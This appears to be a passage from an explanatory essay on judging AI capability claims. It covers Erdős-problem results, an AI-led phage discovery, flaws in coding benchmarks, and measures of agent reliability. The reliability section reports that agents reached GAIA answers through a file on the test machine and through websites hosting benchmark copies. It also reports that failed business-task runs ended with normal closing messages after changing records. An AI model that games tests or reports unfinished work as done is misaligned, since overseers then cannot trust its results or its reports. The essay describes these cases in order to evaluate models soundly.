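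Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tested five AI models on open conjectures posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that he considered both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

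The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, less systematically and often with more money. The totals, including the first run, were:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every problem had offered the same 7% chance, about three attempts at each should have cracked around a dozen of them. Astra cracked five, and two of those it solved every time. Repetition clearly helped with the middle three, and it did nothing for the rest. (That is weak evidence about any single problem, since a model with a one-in-three chance will fail three times running 30% of the time.)

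A cost per success has to include the failed attempts, and the same records show how much they can add. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Companies usually publish something closer to the first figure. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the computing cost of finding ten new results at roughly $2,000. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success.

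Extra attempts are also useless unless the correct ones can be identified. Lean checks proofs automatically. For some of the problems in First Proof, the ten-problem trial that Howlett reported on in February 2026, OpenAI used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts to submit. If the bakery's owner received eight tax returns, two of them correct, she would need her accountant to find those two.

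### What GPT-5 found in October 2025

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* records. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked a problem as "open" if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers with solutions he had missed.

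Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* notes that Sébastien Bubeck, whose argument about long proofs came up earlier, had also written "found solutions" although he knew what the model had contributed. The phrase is accurate if "found" means locating existing solutions in the literature.

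GPT-5 had still demonstrated a useful ability to search the literature, though this was not the capability claimed in the announcement. Relevant papers can be scattered across journals and use different names for the same idea, and Tao considered this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from repeating a published proof to combining known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians often do. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known methods. He makes an exception for a few famous problems, whose solutions he calls a watershed.

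One of those came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. External mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems rather than targeting this one, so here too, how many it failed to solve matters in judging the model.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the result couldn't show the new model was an improvement without a control, meaning a test of whether older models could do the same. A mathematician soon reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already use. The breakthrough may have come in May because that was when someone asked a model to solve the problem. But the reproduction is an imperfect control, because anyone repeating a success has chosen, from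 hundreds of open problems, one they know a model can solve.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Exceptions to the standard procedure included a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up people edited for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

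A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

Many of the results came with Lean code, so checking them didn't depend on anyone's careful reading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%, had Lean code at release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later gave a figure of 42% of the main results, and the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) gave about 45% of the papers.

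A proof that passes the checker is correct even if the model failed on 3,600 other problems. Usually, failed attempts do matter. If a drug company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, for instance, one will probably look like a success by chance, so a doctor needs to know about the other 19. Checking a proof can also be very fast. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November and supplied about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

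Lean certifies only the statement in the code, so somebody still has to compare it with the statement in the announcement. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, though he thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A complaint about OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, is more serious, and it could be right even if the code has no errors. OpenAI said it had proved part of a Millennium Prize problem, but *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem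 specifically excludes.

How dependable the model is at mathematics is a separate matter, and for that the failures are essential. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a hit rate of 9%. With so many problems, luck could hardly have moved that figure by more than a percentage point. The trouble is in knowing what it measures:

- The 372 include partial progress as well as full solutions. Counting only the problems that had Lean code at release gives 3%.
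- OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If it left out minor successes, the true rate is higher.
- Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific. A rate for questions of its own choosing might not carry over to anyone else's.
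- OpenAI didn't publish the list of failures, so a topologist can't tell whether the model solved half of the problems in her field or none.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to release the unsolved problems too. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also advises treating the claim that one agent with one prompt did the work as unverified until outsiders can run the model. His caution about human help is reasonable, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorems with checked proofs.

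Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

Astra's two successes in 68 problems are better evidence of a success rate than this, although they look weak by comparison. Bloom fixed the list of problems beforehand, the researchers reported every attempt, and anyone can download the code and repeat the test. With only 68 problems, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's 9% even before allowing for the different model and problems.

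The success rate depended on the budget. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the main run, at a cost of $405, but the researchers didn't count it because they had underestimated Astra's prices and accidentally let it overspend. With a budget of $500, the score would have been 4% instead of 3%.

### A pattern in viral DNA

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 sequences, picked out 3,500 and narrowed those to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase.

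The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the finding a "Claude-led discovery" of what might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Laboratory experiments confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, but Anthropic doesn't know what the system does in nature. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results are very interesting but preliminary and don't demonstrate gene editing.

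Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding" (CNN report in Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had used Claude extensively during his research and shared unpublished material with it.

That raises a harder contamination problem than the Erdős episode did. Bloom could settle the Erdős question by pointing to published papers, but nobody outside Anthropic can look through everything that might have reached Claude. The company says that it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only the repeats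 beside it as new.

Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. CNN reported that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The two accounts may not be far apart, since choosing this family of enzymes was already a substantial decision, and a biologist who knows where to look can contribute much of a discovery with a one-sentence instruction.

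If Claude worked independently, Mestre's claim makes the finding less original but more credible, because a specialist had judged the same pattern worth studying. The finding would then be a good demonstration that agents can search DNA databases for leads, though the discovery of a gene-editing tool is still only plausible.

A success rate would be much harder to get, because someone would have to test all 20 finalists in the laboratory, including the less interesting ones. If each took one scientist six months, evaluating a 21-hour search would take ten years of work. A 2% success rate can be workable in mathematics, where a computer discards the other 98%, but a laboratory with the same rate would run 49 failed tests for each discovery.

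### From first success to dependable success

If AI systems usually went from succeeding occasionally to succeeding reliably within a year or two, a single demonstration would be a useful early warning. A few cases give some idea of how long this takes.

School arithmetic is the clearest example of a first success becoming an established capability. Researchers at OpenAI celebrated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on a set of word problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. By 2023, Mint reports, the company's top model did the same exam with ease. That took about two years, but counting from a score of 55%, which came well after the first success.

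First Proof suggests a faster pace for research mathematics. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems in February 2026, but only two held up. In a second round, completed by the start of September, at least one of four systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. But the second round used different problems, and taking the best of four systems is a form of pass@k. The February score also understates what AI could do at the time, since OpenAI believed at least five of its unreleased model's proofs were probably right.

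AI can't yet solve major Erdős problems dependably. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of comparable importance by August 2026. Astra's success rate on the next 68 was 3%.

These three cases are thin evidence. All come from mathematics, where checking is unusually easy, and only the first tracks scores on the same test from poor to nearly perfect. People also tend to look up the history of a task after AI has mastered it, which leaves out first successes that led nowhere. The cases show that the step can take less than two years, but not how long it typically takes, least of all in biology or tax.

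When a computer can check the answers, there is reason to expect occasional success to become dependable. Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model tries a problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves provides nothing to reward. If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, a 2% success rate per attempt gives a 28% chance of at least one correct answer to reward, while a 0.01% rate gives a chance of about 0.2%. On this view, the first success matters a great deal because training can then start to make success more frequent.

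*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models' performance on several sets of mathematical problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but had reduced the range of problems they could solve at all.

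In an invented example, training raises a model's pass@1 but lowers its pass@50. Before training, the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@50 is 99.5%. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so both figures are 60%. This is a large improvement for a user who wants one good answer. But anyone who saw the old model solve one of those 40 problems and predicted that it would soon do so reliably was wrong.

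*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the model solves unreliably in one attempt but does solve given enough attempts. Training can commit the model to one approach too early and destroy others that occasionally worked. The paper proposes a training method to prevent this by preserving existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

Others dispute the measurement. A model that guesses blindly among ten possible answers has a 99.5% chance of being right at least once in 50 attempts (its pass@50). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that standard, training improved results for any number of attempts, and some of the untrained models' occasional successes were apparently correct answers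 reached through incorrect reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can even make previously unsolvable problems solvable, if it turns the hardest examples into ones the model can learn from.

Both camps agree that training raises the success rate on a single attempt. So when a program can check the answers, repeated success with sound reasoning is decent evidence that later models will be more dependable on similar tasks. It's weaker evidence about harder tasks with the same name, because the first problems models solve will tend to be the easiest. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes current models as very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit".

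## Test scores and repeated runs

A benchmark corrects the main weakness of a single demonstration, because the testers choose the tasks in advance and count the failures. Bloom's list of 68 Erdős conjectures, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, was in effect a small benchmark. By itself, though, a score shows only that one version of a model, with certain tools, passed, for example, 70% of a particular set of tasks under a particular scoring rule. Most people want to know something broader, such as whether the model can program, practise law or do a bakery's taxes. The score helps answer such questions only if the tasks fairly represent the work.

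*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that when construct validity is weak, researchers draw poorly supported conclusions and governments base policy on them.

### The bar examination

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Tech Brew (2024) reported that the score was 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

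Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that GPT-4's reported percentile was far too high. GPT-4 came close to the 90th percentile only when compared with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had already failed in July, so they scored well below the usual candidates. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 placed at about the 68th or 69th percentile. Compared with first-time test takers, it placed at the 62nd overall and the 42nd on the essays, according to The Tech Tribune's *MIT*. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who calculated the original percentile rejected his conclusion.

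GPT-4 is long out of date, but percentiles are still easy to misread. The same score of 297 can look excellent or fairly ordinary depending on who else took the test, so a percentile means little without a description of the comparison group.

Even the correct percentile wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 could practise law. The exam works reasonably well for people because those who can answer the questions have usually spent years at law school, where they also learned skills the exam doesn't cover. A language model can learn to answer the questions without learning to interview a client or notice that a document is missing.

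### Faulty tests and remembered answers

The most closely examined benchmarks are in programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers had fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the old code and a description of the problem, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen the problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

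The screening missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details nobody could have inferred. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

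That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a flawless programmer would score 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it would seem nearly flawless.

But the models had also been trained on some of the answers, which researchers call *contamination*. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about the option from a later version of the software.

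The faulty tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, and nobody can recover the true success rate by subtracting one effect from the other. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

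Models scored 80% on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Part of the explanation is that some tests are too lenient. The engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks would accept an incomplete fix. Some of the rise from 23% to 80% was surely real progress, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

### Work that a machine can grade

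Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, because checking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a post on the blog arachnemag, calls this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Developers also find these tasks the easiest to train models on, because the marking is automatic. Scores on them may therefore rise sooner than performance on work that involves vague instructions, colleagues and unwritten rules.

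Human-in-Loop-Bench, one of arachnemag's examples, measures the difference directly. It removes information that the agent needs from programming and database tasks, so the agent has to notice the gap and ask. The models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, and 4% to 24% when information was missing. These models are no longer the latest, but the size of the drop shows how much of a job a benchmark can leave out just by describing each task completely.

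METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines something else that test scores omit, the judgement of the person who receives the work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. The four reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

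That estimate allows for the maintainers' own strictness. METR gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score after this adjustment and 35 points below it before. With only 47 human fixes, the 68% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

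The maintainers' objections ranged from untidy code to changes that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of these problems. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually insist on. The experiment shows that passing SWE-bench was a poor substitute for acceptance, but it doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest of the five models was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

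A more recent benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tries to build the maintainer's standards into the marking. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 new tasks for 87 open-source projects, and kept 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination. The team works for Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Partial solutions earn credit, but the score is capped if the change lacks something essential. On some tasks, the agent gets zero if it breaks a rule, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests.

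In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts and 23.4% of Astra's were completely right. A typical programmer would see higher figures, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that the best models found hard. The figures are slightly inflated, though, because the testers replaced attempts that ran out of steps or output space instead of counting them as failures. No maintainer reviewed the models' final changes, so METR's question remains unanswered for these models.

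Two good benchmarks can produce different results for the same models. Four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, another set of original programming tasks, but their scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE were spread over almost 35 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The tests differ in their tasks, marking and the tools they give the models, and a buyer comparing models for coding would rank them differently depending on which test they used.

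### Why an average hides reliability

Imagine two AI systems that each get 50% on a benchmark. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half. The other has an even chance on every task, every time. Testers can tell them apart by running each task five times and calculating pass@5, the chance of at least one success, and pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed. For the second system, these are

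pass@5 = 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

pass^5 = 0.5⁵ = 0.03

| System | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

If these were tax agents, the bakery's accountant would want the first, because she could learn which kinds of return it handles and do the others herself. The second could get any return wrong on any day. In mathematics, the second would be far more valuable, because a computer can discard the wrong proofs.

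*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *WRIT* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate it. Testers run a task n times, count the c successes, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

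Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, both runs are successes in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Pass^5 can't be calculated from the average alone, as the two systems show, but one reported figure may have been. arachnemag reports that on TaxBench, a set of tasks drawn from real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged about 78% and had a pass^5 of about 29%. A pass^5 that low would be alarming for the bakery, but 0.78⁵ is also about 0.29. Either the model was equally likely to succeed on every task, which would be strange for a mixture of easy and hard tax questions, or somebody calculated the pass^5 from the average.

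### Twelve measures of reliability

Consistency is only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers treat reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and drew up twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
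| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, when data arrive in a different format, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong (discrimination), and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How often the agent obeys its rules (compliance), and how serious the harm is when it doesn't |

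The measure of outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each, and solves them five, four, three and zero times. The values of p are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which gives

(1 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 1) / 4 = 0.60

The measure is designed to be separate from accuracy, so a task that the agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent, just like one it always solves. The consistency score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

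Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. (Other researchers had found errors in the other 24.) Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each request, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model checked the transcripts for broken rules.

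Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration clearly improved. Earlier models tended to be overconfident, while recent models, particularly Anthropic's, have confidence closer to their success rates. Compliance also improved, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

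Outcome consistency barely improved, and discrimination on GAIA did not improve, with some of the newest models doing worse than older ones. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online table of results, the most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time but had a discrimination score of 0.54, where random guessing would give 0.5. Such an agent may correctly estimate that it fails about one task in five but be almost unable to identify which one, so its warnings would be little better for the bakery than none.

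The agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. For example, an agent might recover from a failed web search but make a mistake because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, and so vary more from run to run.

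### How far to trust these results

The slow progress in consistency is partly a product of the formula. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and its successor solves it in three of five, the new model is more useful, but its consistency on that task is 0.04, down from 1. The same effect appears in the tracker, where the least accurate agent succeeded only 17% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that succeeded 50% of the time had 0.55. The finding that agents often can't repeat their successes is sound, but the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is weaker because equal gains on the two scales don't mean the same thing.

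Running each task only five times also makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but it would score about 0.2 on average because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

The paper's preprint contained a different error. It scored every task with mixed results as zero, so outcome-consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low. The final version corrects the error.

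The researchers also found contamination here while checking their set-up. Agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer, and many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results.

Other limits are harder to fix. The two benchmarks cover a small part of the work people give to agents, and 26 airline tasks is a very small sample. The researchers used a single scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) for each benchmark, and another scaffold might produce a different pattern. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors.

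Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would get an excellent average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts. This suits a buyer better, because an agent's good calibration doesn't make up for an unauthorised payment.

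### Results from newer models

Several later studies have repeated tasks with newer models, but most report only whether the agent succeeded, not all twelve measures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program then checks the company's records for wrong, missing or unwanted changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Vrdoljak and colleagues, counting only completely correct work.

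| Test | Model | Average | Succeeded on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Programming tasks, 5 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% |
| Programming tasks, 5 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% |

Opus 5's fall from 66.5% to 47.5%, which Li and colleagues describe as steep, looks quite mild compared with what chance would produce. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. It did so on about 241 of the 507 tasks, so it behaves more like the imaginary system that always solves the same half. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the other imaginary system, since it solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

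A company could give Opus 5 the tasks it always gets right, if the company can recognise them. Even then, Opus 5 could succeed 20 times in a row on a task and still have a failure rate of up to about 14% on it. After five successes in a row, the rate could be as high as 45%, which is a reason to be careful with the programming figures.

The failures are also easy to miss. Many failed attempts at business tasks ended normally after the agent had changed the records, so a manager who read only the agent's closing message could think the job was done.

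A newer model isn't always more dependable at a particular job. GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures that other models couldn't, but it averaged 58.3% on the business tasks, below the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%.

Recorded successes can also be less reliable than they look. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. Someone who ran each task only once would have counted some of the other 12 as solved, and could not have distinguished them from the tasks the agent passed every time.

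Running the same tasks again doesn't make up for having too few tasks. When Vrdoljak and colleagues repeated their 100 tasks, the models' overall scores moved by less than two points either way. But they estimate that a different, equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move a score by three to six points. Repeated runs show how reliably an agent does the same task, but a wider range of tasks is needed to show whether it can do new ones.

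### Does reliability take care of itself?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always says that it is certain. One could argue from this that developers should simply make models more capable, and that a separate measure of reliability is redundant.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this in an appendix. They accept the argument for a model with perfect accuracy, but note that current models fall far short of it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can study and its users can avoid, while the other fails on different tasks in each run.

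The programming results support them. Opus 5.5 and Astra had similar average scores, but Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once, against 36 for Astra, while Astra solved 15 tasks every time, against 9 for Opus 5.5. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check several attempts or needs the first one to be right.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If 5% of all runs fail and each task has five runs, the failures can affect at most 25% of the tasks. So a model that averages 95% must have a pass^5 of at least 75%, and one that averages 99% must have at least 95%. For a model that averages 50%, pass^5 could be anything from 0% to 50%. Consistency is therefore most worth measuring in the middle of the range, where the best models scored on the business tasks.

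But that arithmetic applies only to repeats of the same tasks in the same words. A model could average 99% on a benchmark and still fail when a request is rephrased. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining 1% are minor errors, such as misspelt names, or serious ones, such as deleted records.

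## Trends across successive models

A benchmark score describes one model. When testers give the same benchmark to each new model, they can also measure how quickly the scores are rising. Forecasters often extend that trend to a level no model has reached to estimate when a capability that is still only plausible will arrive. The estimated date depends heavily on how they measure progress and how far back they start the trend.

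### Why percentage points mislead

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero for a while, rise quickly through the middle and flatten near the top. One reason is that most tasks in a typical benchmark are of medium difficulty, so a small improvement lets a middling model solve many new tasks but a weak or strong model only a few.

Forecasters therefore often convert scores into log-odds before drawing a line through them. If p is the success rate,

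log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 2% has −3.9 and 98% has +3.9. Suppose the first model to take a test scores 2%, and each generation after it adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5:

| Generation | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 2% | |
| 2 | −2.4 | 8% | 6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 29% | 21 |
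| 4 | 0.6 | 65% | 36 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 89% | 24 |

Extending the rise from 2% to 8% in percentage points would predict 14% and then 20%, but the actual scores would be 29% and 65%. Extending the rise from 29% to 65% the same way would predict an impossible 101%. Log-odds also give a better idea of how much work is left near the end. After 89%, two more equal steps in log-odds lead to 97% and 99.4%, so a tax agent that gets nine returns in ten right might still be two generations short of one that an owner could leave unsupervised.

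Equal steps between generations are an assumption, and at low scores the starting point is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on the Erdős conjectures could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, a range of 3.3 in log-odds, or more than two generations of progress in the table. If Astra's successor gains another 1.5, its success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 33%.

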